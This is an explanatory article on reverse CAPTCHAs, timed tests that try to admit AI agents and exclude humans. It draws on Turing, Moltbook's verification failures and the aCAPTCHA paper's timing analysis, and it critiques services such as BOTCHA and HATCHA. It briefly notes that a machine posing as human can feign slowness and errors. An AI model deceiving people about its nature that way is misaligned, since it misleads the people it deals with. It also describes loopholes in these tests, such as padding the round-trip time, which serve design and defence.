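# Verifying that a remote party is an AI agent and not a human: timed challenges and their limits

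## What a reverse CAPTCHA is and why anyone wants one

A reverse CAPTCHA is a test that an AI agent or other program can pass easily but a person working without one cannot. Websites use it to admit software and keep people out. Most designs rely on speed. The site sends a small task, such as a calculation or instructions to read and follow, and accepts the answer only if it arrives within seconds. The name comes from the CAPTCHA, which websites have used for more than twenty years to try to admit people and keep software out.

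### The ordinary CAPTCHA and its reversal

*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defined an ordinary CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass and current computer programs cannot. One of its examples was ballot stuffing in an online poll that the technology site Slashdot ran in November 1999 on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and every other school got fewer than 1,000. Programs were also opening free Yahoo email accounts by the thousand, so Yahoo adopted one of the group's CAPTCHAs, which required users to read a distorted word.

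In their terms, the verifier sets the test and decides whether to accept the answer, and the prover is whoever answers. Their definition requires that at least a fraction α of people pass with a probability greater than β. It must also be hard to write a program that passes with a probability greater than η, meaning that any such program would also solve an AI problem that researchers agree is unsolved. They conceded that nobody could prove a test impossible for programs, because the human brain is, on a mechanistic view, a program that passes it. A CAPTCHA therefore depends on the gap between what people and software can do at the time. A modest gap is enough because the verifier can repeat the test. A program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row one time in a hundred.

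The gap has narrowed a good deal. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA, and four of the models read distorted text correctly every time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across all ten kinds, though the others ranged from 74% down to 9%. Designers can still find puzzles that work. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes a new set that people passed on the first attempt 98.8% of the time, while agents built on the models of early 2026 mostly failed, often by clicking "Submit" where the puzzle called for a drag or a rotation. But two large services, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, had already dropped puzzles and score the visitor's behavior instead (Xu, Li and colleagues, *ACAPTCHA*, 2026).

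The same progress has also given AI systems an advantage over people at some tasks. Xu and colleagues observe that there are now many tasks that AI systems handle readily and people cannot finish in a short time. A reverse CAPTCHA depends on such tasks, which an ordinary CAPTCHA can't use because they would lock out the people the site wants.

The idea is older than either test. Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. While considering whether the game is unfair to the machine, Turing remarked that a man pretending to be the machine would do very poorly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. This appears to be the first statement of the principle, and it already includes the two things a reverse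 CAPTCHA measures, time and correctness.

In a specimen exchange in the same paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the wrong answer, 105621 instead of 105721. Turing does not specify who is answering, but a machine designed to pass as human would do well to answer this way. A machine can deliberately delay its answers and make mistakes, but a person cannot calculate faster at will. A fast reply is therefore decent evidence that a machine took part, while a slow reply does little to rule one out.

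Turing also assumes that the man has no machine of his own. A page later he mentions people who calculate for a living and may use a "desk machine", and a man with one next to the teleprinter would have been much harder to catch. An *unaided human* is a person who answers without the help of a model or program. A timed test might exclude unaided humans, but whether it can exclude people who have such help is a much harder question.

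### Humans, scripts and agents

Turing's interrogator had to tell two kinds of player apart, but a web service now has at least three kinds of visitor: people, scripts and agents. *Scripts* are programs that follow fixed rules and use no language model, such as a few lines of code that post the same advertisement every hour. *Agents* are programs in which a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) interprets information and chooses actions, such as which web request to send next. The difference between scripts and agents matters when designing a test, because a sum that no person could do in two seconds is as easy for a script as for an agent.

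Xu and colleagues turned these classes into something that a verifier can check from outside, without seeing how the visitor works. They score each party on three capabilities, written ⟨*x*, *r*, *s*⟩, with a 1 or a 0 for each:

- *x* is action, for example sending web requests;
- *r* is general reasoning, which includes understanding instructions in ordinary language;
- *s* is persistent state, meaning that the party retains information from one round of the exchange to the next.

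A capability counts only if the party can exercise it within a time limit τ, which the verifier sets far above the time an AI system needs and far below the time a human needs (T_AI ≪ τ ≪ T_human in the paper's notation). An agent scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. An ordinary script can act and remember but cannot reason, so it has *r* = 0. The script class also includes programs that merely forward text to a language model and return the reply. These cannot act, so they have *x* = 0. A person has all three capabilities but exercises each too slowly, and so scores ⟨0, 0, 0⟩.

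This scheme separates people from agents only by response time, so anything that speeds up a person's answers, such as an agent running on their laptop, puts that person in the agent class. Xu and colleagues intended the scheme to ignore how a party is built, which is sensible for a verifier who sees only messages. But "agent" then also covers a program whose owner dictated every word it posted.

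A service may have four separate questions about a visitor. Is it automated? Does a language model help produce its answers? Which person or company, called the operator, sent it? Does a human direct it by deciding some or all of what it says or does? An agent that answers a test itself while a human directs it is a *directed agent*. Leaving aside the operator, the answers for the common cases are as follows.

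| Who is at the other end | Automated? | Language model takes part? | Human directs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person typing by hand | No | No | Yes |
| A person using a script to send text they wrote | Yes | No | Yes |
| A script running on a schedule | Yes | No | Only through rules written earlier |
| A directed agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent left to choose for itself | Yes | Yes | No |

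A perfect test of fast reading and reasoning would admit AI agents and reject everyone else. It would not distinguish agents directed by a person from agents acting on their own.

There is no column for the operator because the operator's identity does not depend on any of the other columns. Websites establish who sent a visitor through credentials, which are passwords, keys and certificates issued to a known party. As Xu and colleagues note, an operator can enroll a person, a script and an agent and obtain identical credentials for all three, so the service cannot distinguish them by their credentials.

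Human direction is also the only one of the four that comes in degrees. An owner may write a post and have the agent submit it, suggest a topic, or write a paragraph about the agent's personality and then leave it alone for a week. Nearly every agent has had some human instruction, so a service that wants to exclude human direction must first decide how much is too much, which no test can determine.

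### Moltbook

These questions were not pressing for most people before Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. Moltbook is a discussion site much like Reddit, but its rules let only AI agents post, comment and vote, while people may watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, who runs Octane AI, built it with his own agent, named Clawd Clawderberg. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agents five days after he began. They had made a little over 124,000 posts, fewer than one for every ten agents, so most had never posted. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts* later put the number of agents at 2.6 million and also described most of them as lurking.

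The agents that did post attracted a lot of attention. Some appeared to discuss their own consciousness, and others proposed a private language that humans could not read. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called what was happening the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently. Readers treated the posts as evidence of what AI systems do when left to themselves, which is reasonable only if AI systems wrote the posts without being told what to write.

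The sign-up procedure gave no such assurance. An owner told their agent to read a page of instructions on the site. The agent then registered through Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the service, and afterward identified itself with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. Field (2026) explains in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that the owner claimed the agent by posting a code from Moltbook on their own social media account. The January 2026 version of Moltbook's *Terms of Service* treated this post as proof of ownership and allowed each X account to claim one agent. These steps concerned who operated an agent, and none checked whether a language model, a script or a person held the key.

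It was weak even as a check on operators. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who probed the site in its first days, got Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X, to post the code phrase for him. That gave him a verified Moltbook account in Grok's name.

People hardly needed such tricks to pose as agents. The cloud security firm Wiz examined the site at the end of January, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a person could post as an "agent" by sending one basic web request. *Wired* journalist Reece Rogers did it by copying the commands meant for agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, concluded that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

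Other accounts belonged to real agents, but humans seem to have directed what they posted. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, looked into some of the most widely shared posts. Two of the best known, about how AIs might communicate in secret, came from agents whose owners were marketing messaging apps for AIs. This suggests, but does not prove, that the owners wrote the posts. Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai made a much broader claim to *MIT Technology Review*, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), that nothing on the site happens "without explicit human direction". This is probably too strong, because Schlicht said the agents returned to the site by themselves about every half hour, and an owner who sets that up does not choose each comment. O'Reilly suspected that people had scripted many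 of the viral posts, but told Field that this was "close to impossible to measure", because the site received only the finished text and had no record of what had produced it.

Wiz's best-known finding is that Moltbook had roughly 88 agents per human owner. The figure comes from the site's database, which held 1.5 million API keys and the records of only about 17,000 human owners. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The database was exposed because the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to it, and the database lacked the access rules that would have made the key harmless. Anyone who found the key could read and change everything in the database.

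The count is weaker evidence than that. Moltbook set no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, and Nagli had himself created about 500,000 of the 1.5 million, according to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All?*. Without those, the average falls to about 59. An average of 88 agents per owner is also hard to reconcile with a rule of one agent per X account, unless most registrations were empty accounts that nobody had formally claimed. Moltbook's later figures suggest that they were. In June 2026 it listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which human owners had verified 206,839, about 7%. The ratio does show that the headline membership figure meant very little, but an owner's name in a database is no evidence of who wrote a post.

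The exposed keys let a thief post as any agent on the site, because a key was an agent's only proof of identity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as impersonation at scale. A reverse CAPTCHA does not stop a thief who can use an agent to pass it.

Moltbook repaired the database within hours of Wiz's warnings, and in February it began requiring users to solve an arithmetic puzzle written in scrambled text before posting. On March 10, Meta announced that it was buying the site. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). Meta still owns Moltbook, which remains open.

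Moltbook changed its rules within days of the sale. Under the January terms, agents were "responsible for the content they post" and owners only had to monitor and manage them. The March terms give agents no legal standing and set a minimum age of 13 for users, according to Digital Today. They also make each user "solely responsible" for what their agents do, "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", as quoted in AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*. To assign blame, Moltbook now needs to know whose agent made a post, but no longer whether a human directed it. The change doesn't help people who read the posts to learn about AI, because they still need to know whether a human was directing the agent.

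### Who else wants the test, and what a mistake costs

A test is *sound* to the extent that it rejects those it should reject, and *complete* to the extent that it accepts those it should accept. How much each property matters depends heavily on who is using the test.

Some services have little need to keep humans out. Rheingold (2026) quotes the front page of 1F916, another public forum for agents, whose operators admit that nothing stops a human from posting by hand and call their walls "an invitation, not a fence". Interfaces that serve content in a form meant for agents, as Cloudflare now does, are probably in a similar position. A person who reads such a page does little harm, but a test that rejected a genuine agent would deprive its owner of the result they sent it to fetch. For these services, completeness (accepting every genuine agent) matters more than excluding humans.

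Marketplaces such as ClawTasks, where agents hire other agents and pay them in cryptocurrency, have more at stake. Xu and colleagues warn that an impostor whom the other agents trust as a peer could disrupt how they delegate work or feed them false information. The danger may not come from the impostor being human, since a hostile agent could do the same and would pass the test legitimately. A buyer who gets good work from a person loses nothing unless the price or deadline was set for a machine, or the buyer's agent trusts anything that has passed as an agent.

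Researchers may have the most to lose from a wrong label. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analyzed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active accounts on Moltbook, which they describe as "exclusively populated by AI agents". They found many of the statistical regularities of human communities. For example, a few accounts and posts drew most of the activity, and attention faded with time. But upvotes grew differently with the size of a discussion than they do in human communities. If people wrote or dictated a substantial share of the material, the resemblance to human behavior could come partly from them, and the true difference might be larger than the measured one. A test that excluded only unaided humans would be of limited help here, because posts that people dictated to agents would remain.

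Customers who pay for an AI service also want to know that they are getting one. Facebook's virtual assistant M, which the company began in 2015 and offered to a small test audience, passed a conversation to a human operator, without telling the user, whenever the software did not understand a request. Human operators answered more than 70% of requests. A customer may therefore have sent a stranger something they would only have typed to a machine, and will have a false idea of what the software can do. Here the customer is the verifier and the company is the prover. The company could easily have passed a quick test without intending to cheat, because M's software could have solved a simple sum by itself and then handed the next, harder message to a person.

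## Setting the time limit: how slow people are and how fast agents are

A timed test works only if the time limit τ is far above an agent's time and far below a person's (T_AI ≪ τ ≪ T_human). If τ is too short, the test rejects slow agents and loses completeness, and if it is too long, the test admits quick people and loses soundness. The choice of τ should therefore depend on the times of the slowest genuine agents and the fastest people, rather than on typical times.

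Xu and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to work out a time limit, for their own test, aCAPTCHA. In each of three rounds, the prover receives a technical passage with a question about it and must send back a short answer within a time limit, which is the only thing that keeps people out.

### How long a person needs

Their lower bound for one round adds up the time a person needs to read the passage, choose an answer and type it:

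T_human ≥ L/R_read + T_PRP + A/R_type

- *L* is the length of the passage in text tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word;
- *R_read* is reading speed, about 5 text tokens per second;
- *T_PRP* is the time needed to choose a response, at least 0.35 seconds (PRP stands for psychological refractory period, the delay that occurs because people cannot choose two responses at once);
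- *A* is the length of the answer in text tokens;
- *R_type* is typing speed, about 0.9 text tokens per second.

The passages in Xu and colleagues' trial averaged 682 text tokens, and they allowed 10 tokens for the answer. A person needs 136.4 seconds to read the passage, 0.35 to choose and 11.1 to type, or about 148 seconds per round and 444 seconds for three rounds. Xu and colleagues call this a strict lower bound because it leaves out thinking, rereading and mistakes.

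The formula assumes roughly average reading and typing speeds, so some people can read or type faster than it allows for. The reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words per minute, and most fell between 175 and 300. That average is 5.3 text tokens per second, which the formula rounds down, so it assumes a reading speed slightly slower than the average adult's.

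Xu and colleagues describe the typing speed they use, about 40 words per minute, as that of an expert, but the study they cite does not support this. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) recorded about 169,000 volunteers, who averaged 52 words per minute. The fastest tenth exceeded 78, and some reached 120 or more. The volunteers came from a website for testing and improving typing, so they may well be faster than the general public, but people who set out to beat a timed test might be too. The error makes little difference here, because typing accounts for only 11 of the 148 seconds, and someone who copies and pastes the answer skips most of that.

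The length of the passage matters far more. Passages in the trial ranged from 352 to 1,124 text tokens but all had the same time limit, so a person has the best chance of finishing in time with the shortest. Xu and colleagues applied their formula only to the average passage, but for the shortest it gives 82 seconds.

A person racing a clock would also read faster than usual. Brysbaert's review includes a 1901 experiment in which university students read pages of a novel as fast as they could while still following the story, and reached 493 words per minute. It also gives an estimate of 650 words per minute for scanning a text for particular words. Above 1,000, readers understand far less. The times below, which appear in neither paper, apply the formula of Xu and colleagues to these speeds and allow one second for pasting the answer.

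| Way of reading | Words per minute | Shortest passage (352 text tokens) | Average passage (682 text tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult, non-fiction | 238 | 68 s | 130 s |
| Top of the usual adult range | 300 | 54 s | 104 s |
| Students reading a novel at full speed | 493 | 33 s | 64 s |
| Scanning for words | 650 | 26 s | 49 s |
| Limit of reading with understanding | 1,000 | 17 s | 32 s |

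Xu and colleagues set τ at 15 seconds in their trial, and all the times in the table are longer. The passages are dense technical reports, which people read more slowly than novels. A person who reads the whole passage therefore has almost no chance of answering in time, even though the "strict" lower bound is about twice what it should be for a very fast reader.

### How long an agent needs

The corresponding formula for an agent is:

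T_LLM ≈ T_prefill(L) + A × T_tok + T_action

*T_prefill* is the time the model takes to process the passage, which Xu and colleagues expect to be less than a second. It is short because the model processes all the text tokens together, while a person reads them in order. *T_tok* is the time to write each token of the answer, which they put at 20 to 50 milliseconds, and *T_action* is the time to act on the result, for example by sending a web request. A ten-token answer adds at most half a second, so by this formula an agent should need only a second or two plus the time for the request.

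The trial used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.6 at a high effort setting. The agent received the server's address and a description of the task in ordinary language, but no software written for the test. Over 20 sessions, the server recorded 47 rounds, with a median response time of 7.1 seconds.

This is fast, but several times slower than the formula suggests, probably because the formula leaves out reasoning, the text that many models write for themselves before they answer. Models write reasoning one text token at a time, like the answer itself. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per text token, five extra seconds amount to only 100 to 250 text tokens. Reasoning and the commands that Claude Code had to write to send its answers could easily account for that.

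In 18 of the 20 sessions, the agent finished every recorded round within the 15-second limit. Xu and colleagues report this as a 90% pass rate and conclude that the agent completes the test reliably. But this rate measures only speed, and passing also requires three correct answers.

They do not report how many sessions passed, but the number of rounds shows that at most 13 of the 20 (65%) could have. Twenty complete sessions would have produced 60 rounds, and the server recorded 47, so 13 are missing. A session ends at the first wrong or late answer, so failing in the first round loses two rounds and failing in the second loses one. At least seven sessions must therefore have failed in the first two rounds. Failing in the third round loses no rounds, so the number that passed could be lower than 13.

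Xu and colleagues say that some sessions ended early because of incorrect answers, so a longer limit would not have helped most of them. The agent may have misread the passage, or given a correct answer in a form the server did not accept. Either way, a genuine agent failed at least a third of the time, which is a serious defect in a test meant to admit agents. The result also covers only one agent, although Xu and colleagues list trials with several models among their contributions.

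### The range of workable limits

Xu and colleagues simulated 500 human attempts rather than testing people, drawing the length of each passage at random from the range in their trial. They set the average reading speed at 3.3 text tokens per second to reflect the difficulty of technical prose. For each attempt, they added 1.5 to 3 seconds for deciding and 5 to 20 seconds for rereading and similar tasks. The median time was about 250 seconds.

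They then varied τ from 1 to 600 seconds and compared the simulated people with a smooth curve fitted to the agent's 20 sessions. More than 95% of agent sessions were fast enough when τ was about 16 seconds or longer, and fewer than 5% of the simulated people were fast enough when it was about 89 seconds or shorter. Xu and colleagues conclude that τ can be anywhere between these two figures without much harm. They chose 15 seconds, just below this range, where the curve puts 94% of agent sessions within the limit.

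The lower end is based on only 20 sessions with one agent, but those were measured, while the upper end depends almost entirely on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation caps reading speed at 5 text tokens per second, or 225 words per minute, which is slower than Brysbaert's average adult. A low average is reasonable for technical prose, but the cap is harder to defend because a time limit has to stop even unusually fast readers. With the shortest passage, an average adult who understood everything at the first reading would answer in 68 seconds, well within an 89-second limit.

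A limit near 15 or 20 seconds is therefore much safer than one near 89. Xu and colleagues accept that their model might not match how people perform, and that a trial with human participants would let them set τ from observed times. The trial should recruit fast readers and pay them for passing, because ordinary volunteers would probably make the limit look safer than it is.

### People who search instead of reading

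Both the formula and the simulation assume that a person reads the whole passage. Someone who uses a browser's find command might not have to. Suppose that the relevant part is 60 text tokens long and that the person finds it at once and pastes the answer in one second. The formula then gives 60/5 + 0.35 + 1, or about 13 seconds, which is under the limit. (This calculation, like the others in this part, is not in the paper.)

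The margin is small, because the 13 seconds don't include reading the question or searching for the relevant part. One of the sample questions is 25 words long, or about 33 text tokens, which adds nearly seven seconds, so an average reader would take 20 seconds and fail. At the speed of the students in 1901, reading the question and the relevant part takes under nine seconds, which leaves about five for the search. With a limit of 30 seconds, which Xu and colleagues use in one of their examples, even the average reader has ten seconds to search.

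Xu and colleagues designed the passages to be hard to search. They have a language model write them and instruct it to spread the information for each answer over several nonadjacent paragraphs and to call the same thing by different names. The model must also describe all the possible answers in neutral or favorable terms and include an early conclusion that a later paragraph overturns. Someone who jumps to one promising paragraph should find only part of the answer, or the wrong one. If every question really required most of the passage, a person would have to read about the full length, and the figures in the table above would apply again.

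Their printed example does not achieve this. The passage describes tests on five enzymes, and the first question asks which one showed a persistent deviation across several independent replicates. The answer, PFK1, appears in a single sentence that uses almost the same words as the question, describing a persistent deviation across "three independent replicate assays". Another question asks for the enzyme's alert tier, and searching for "alert tier" finds the answer, "amber". The later rounds are harder to search because their passages refer only indirectly to what the prover found earlier, though a person who had got that far would know the earlier answers.

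This poor example means that a verifier cannot rely on the instructions alone, even if the other passages are harder. The verifier should time a person answering each question with a find command. Lengthening the passage would not help much, since searching ten pages takes about as long as searching one.

### Correcting for network delay

The time a server measures includes the round-trip time, or RTT, which is how long a message takes to reach the other party and a reply to come back. Unless the server corrects for this, an agent that is far away or has a slow connection gets less time to work. The effect is larger when the limit is short. An RTT of 200 milliseconds uses up 40% of a half-second limit but only about 1.3% of a 15-second one.

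Xu and colleagues subtract the RTT from each response time before comparing it with τ. The server estimates the RTT once, at the start of a session, from the TCP handshake, the exchange of short messages that opens an internet connection. The prover's operating system normally handles this handshake. They reason that a cheat who wanted to seem farther away would therefore have to tamper with the operating system, which is harder than adding a pause to a program.

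The published procedure appears to let a program gain time by pausing before its first request. It measures the round-trip time (RTT) from when the server accepts the connection to when the first request arrives, so any pause between the two counts as RTT. If a program waited 20 seconds before sending anything, the server would subtract 20 seconds from every response time, and a 15-second limit would effectively become 35 seconds. The only other restriction is a 120-second limit on the whole session. Timing the handshake messages instead would close this gap, as would capping how much the server subtracts.

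BOTCHA, a service that supplies reverse CAPTCHAs to other websites, extends the limit instead. Its *API Reference* gives the limit as 500 milliseconds, plus twice the RTT, plus 100 milliseconds, so a client with an RTT of 200 milliseconds has one second. The server relies on a timestamp from the client, which the client can falsify. BOTCHA's *Identity Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* explains that the adjustment is meant to avoid penalizing agents for their location, and mentions a cap of five seconds. With the cap, a false timestamp does little to help an unaided human, because nobody could do the required calculations by hand in five seconds, or even in five minutes.

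A correction for round-trip time (RTT) is therefore necessary when the limit is very short, and it is also fairly harmless there. When the limit is 15 seconds or more, the correction is hardly worth making. The verifier could ignore the RTT and give everyone an extra half second instead, which would leave no RTT measurement to falsify.

### Models that reason for longer than the limit

Xu and colleagues expect the gap between agents and people to widen over time, because models keep getting faster and people do not. Recent measurements partly support this. The research group Epoch AI measured how long several models took to begin a reply with reasoning switched off, for inputs from about 50,000 to 900,000 text tokens. The delay had a fixed part of about half a second to two seconds, and a part that grew at least in proportion to the input's length. Xu and colleagues had assumed that this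 second part would grow more slowly than the input.

An agent's reading time makes no practical difference for a passage of a few hundred text tokens. If Epoch AI's curve for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra holds for such short inputs, reading 682 text tokens takes about a hundredth of a second. Another 10,000 text tokens add about 0.2 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but an average adult would need more than half an hour to read them.

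Writing speeds are close to what the formula assumed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at 55 to 69 text tokens per second, depending on the setting, or 14 to 18 milliseconds per token. Claude Opus 5 writes about 53 tokens per second and has a fast mode that is roughly two and a half times the standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

The time limit is hard to set because current models write so much before they answer. If a model writes *R* text tokens of reasoning, the formula needs another term, *R* × T_tok, which can be larger than all the others combined. At the speeds of Claude Fable 5.1, a 15-second limit leaves room for roughly 700 to 900 text tokens of reasoning, after allowing two seconds for everything else.

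Many models use more than that. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Artificial Analysis reports timings for the OpenAI model of that name, which was released in September 2026 and has since been replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra. The model began its answer after 3 seconds at the lowest of its five effort settings, 6 seconds at medium (the default), 37 at high, 97 at the next setting, and 200 at the maximum. The median for models in its price range was 12.6 seconds, which leaves 2.4 seconds of a 15-second limit for writing and sending the answer.

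With a 15-second limit, GPT-6 Astra would probably pass at its two lowest settings and run out of time at the other three. At the two highest, it would miss even an 89-second limit. At the maximum setting it takes 200 seconds, longer than the 148 seconds Xu and colleagues calculated for a human, so with passages of this length, no limit would give it enough time and still be too short for a human.

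The comparison is rough. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)* explains that these times are for inputs of 10,000 text tokens. The length adds only a fraction of a second, but a model may reason less about a simple question on a short passage. Claude Opus 4.6 was also on a high setting when it answered in 7 seconds. An online guestbook, also called BOTCHA, provides a little more evidence. It asks agents to follow written instructions and run a short program within 30 seconds. The two entries it displays took 11 and 12 seconds, so a 15-second limit would have left those agents only 3 or 4 seconds to spare.

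Xu and colleagues warn that a strict limit can reject genuine agents that use smaller models or slow providers. The strongest current models are at least as likely to fail when their owners have set them to think carefully. Owners can avoid this by choosing a lower setting for the test, which reduces GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability only from 55 at high to 52 at medium. An owner could also have a different, faster model take the test, and a pass would then be very weak evidence about the model that uses the service afterward.

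The verifier can also raise the limit if it lengthens the passages too. A limit of 40 seconds would barely admit GPT-6 Astra at its high setting, but a fast reader could finish the shortest passage in 33 seconds. If every passage had at least 2,000 text tokens, someone reading at 1,000 words per minute would need 91 seconds, and the limit would be safe again. The limit would have to exceed 200 seconds to admit the model at its maximum setting. With passages of 10,000 text tokens, the same reader would need seven and a half minutes. The model's owner would pay about ten cents per passage at OpenAI's input price, plus the cost of the reasoning, and a session of three rounds could last more than ten minutes.

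These longer limits are safe only against people who read the passage. They give minutes instead of seconds to someone who searches it or who wants to add a short instruction to an agent taking the test. For most services, it is probably better to keep the limit near 15 or 20 seconds and tell owners to use a fast setting.

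## Hash, puzzle and scrambled-text tests in use

Most reverse CAPTCHAs in use set the prover a short task rather than a long passage to read. The task might be a calculation, a piece of writing that has to meet a numerical condition, or a sum in scrambled text. These tasks are easy to generate, and a server can usually check the answer at once. But they often keep out different visitors from the ones their makers meant to exclude.

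### Calculations

The simplest design is the speed test from the BOTCHA service, which requires five SHA-256 hashes within 500 milliseconds. SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a string of 64 characters (0–9 and a–f). The same input always gives the same string, but a tiny change gives a completely different one. Finding the string requires working through all 64 rounds, which takes a computer microseconds and would take a person with pencil and paper many hours.

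BOTCHA's documentation sets out the exchange:

1. The client (the program making the request) asks for a protected page.
2. The server refuses and sends back five numbers, with an ID for the test.
3. The client computes the hash of each number and keeps the first eight characters. For the number 42, these are 73475cb4.
4. The client repeats its request and adds the ID and the five short strings.
5. The server compares the strings with its own results and checks that they arrived in time. If so, it sends the page.

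Guessing is hopeless, because eight such characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations for each number.

An unaided person cannot pass this test. Neither can a language model on its own, because it needs about half a second just to begin a reply. An agent can pass only by running a program that fetches the numbers and answers without consulting the model. BOTCHA includes such a program in its client library, and its documentation shows a sample pass in 47 milliseconds. A script could start the same program and pass in the same way.

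Xu and colleagues argue that passing the tests in five other projects (ClawCha, Humanproof, MoltCaptcha, Agent Captcha and CaptchAI) proves only that the requester is automated. They say a ten-line script solves the tasks in each, and they are plainly right about hashes.

BOTCHA's default test tries to solve this problem by adding three reasoning questions, such as logic puzzles and analogies, with a limit of 30 seconds. A simple script should fail the questions, and an unaided person will fail the hashes. However, the test doesn't require the same party to do both parts, so a person could leave the hashes to a script while answering the questions themselves, if they can manage one every ten seconds.

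The default also does not apply to access tokens, the credentials that other websites accept for an hour. According to BOTCHA's API documentation, a client only has to solve the hashes to get one. A client can also skip the puzzle by paying a tenth of a cent in cryptocurrency. A token therefore shows only that someone ran a program or paid.

Humanproof, released on February 4, 2026, allows three seconds for a response. One task is to produce a calendar of 366 days with computed values for each day, and another is to find the primes in a list of several hundred numbers and calculate statistics. The site claims that an AI agent finishes the calendar in about 500 milliseconds and that a person would need five to ten minutes, but it publishes no measurements of either.

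The first figure is too short for a language model to write the calendar. Even if each day needed only one text token, Claude Fable 5.1 would take about five seconds to write all 366. Only prewritten code could finish in half a second. Humanproof's easiest task is to choose words whose first letters spell a phrase. A fast model might answer it directly, but a script with a list of words could do it too.

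### Chains of operations and everyday puzzles

The open-source library imrobot gives the client a random string, which it calls the seed, and a list of operations to apply in order. Pechnicki, in *Why I Built a CAPTCHA That Only Bots Can Solve*, gives an example with five steps but not the answer. Worked through, it goes like this:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with the seed | a7f3b2c1d4e5f609 |
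| Reverse it | 906f5e4d1c2b3f7a |
| Change it to capitals | 906F5E4D1C2B3F7A |
| Encode it in base64, a way of rewriting data with 64 characters | OTA2RjVFNEQxQzJCM0Y3QQ== |
| Keep the first 12 characters | OTA2RjVFNEQx |
| Move each letter 13 places along the alphabet | BGN2EwISARDk |

The client sends back the last string. The server checks that the client has not altered the task and that the task has not expired, then repeats the steps and compares the results. A patient person with the base64 table could do this example on paper in several minutes, so it relies mainly on the time limit to exclude humans. Other chains include a simple hash, which makes working by hand much less practical.

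Pechnicki warns in the documentation for imrobot that anyone who can run code in a browser's console can call the library's own solver and pass. The documentation describes a pass as proof that the caller can carry out a fixed calculation, and recommends other methods for identifying which bot is calling. Pechnicki also acknowledges there that the operation named "sha256_hash" applies a simpler function eight times instead of using SHA-256.

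In *Academics Just Formalized "Reverse CAPTCHAs"*, Pechnicki makes a broader claim, presenting imrobot as a working implementation of the idea behind aCAPTCHA, which includes telling agents from scripts. imrobot can't do that, because a script can follow every step in its chains. An option varies the English wording of the displayed instructions, but the page still contains the same steps in a structured form that programs can read.

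HATCHA, from the work-management software company monday.com, uses familiar puzzles. The server sends each question with a token that contains a hash of the correct answer and an expiry time. It signs the token with a secret key so that the client cannot change it unnoticed. The client returns the token with its answer, and the server checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the answer's hash matches the one in the token. The server therefore does not need to store anything.

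The *HATCHA* documentation lists five tasks, each with a 30-second limit, which is long enough for an unaided person to do some of them. monday.com has not published a trial with people, so the last column of this table is an estimate.

| Task | Could an unaided person do it in 30 seconds? |
|---|---|
| Multiply two five-digit numbers | Very few people could |
| Type a random string of 60 to 80 characters backward | A fast typist might; an average one needs 14 to 18 seconds for that much ordinary text |
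| Count one character in a text of about 250 | Often, with some mistakes |
| Sort 15 numbers and give, say, the fourth smallest | Usually |
| Turn binary code into letters | Only someone who knows the code, and only for a short word |

monday.com uses HATCHA where agents sign up for accounts. Its *Agent Account Creation Skill*, a page of instructions for agents, shows that the multiplication task is switched off unless the client requests it. This leaves out the puzzle that people would find hardest. A person who got a difficult puzzle could also ask for another, since the page mentions no specific limit on requests for puzzles. A script has an even easier time, because the page explains how to solve each type. HATCHA is therefore weak against both people and scripts, though a small model that cannot run code might well fail it, since reversing long strings and counting letters are awkward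 for a system that reads text tokens instead of single characters.

Some tests set time limits so short that they would probably reject most agents. ClawHub's *ClawPrint* describes a test in which the prover must multiply two eight-digit numbers within 100 milliseconds. According to the description, anyone who answers incorrectly or too late is "likely human". This does not follow, because network delay alone could make an agent miss the limit.

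Clawptcha also has a task in which the visitor must click a button within 100 milliseconds of its appearing. An agent that has to look at the page and query its model for what to do would be seconds too late. Another task requires the visitor to compute a chain of five SHA-256 hashes within one second, each from the one before.

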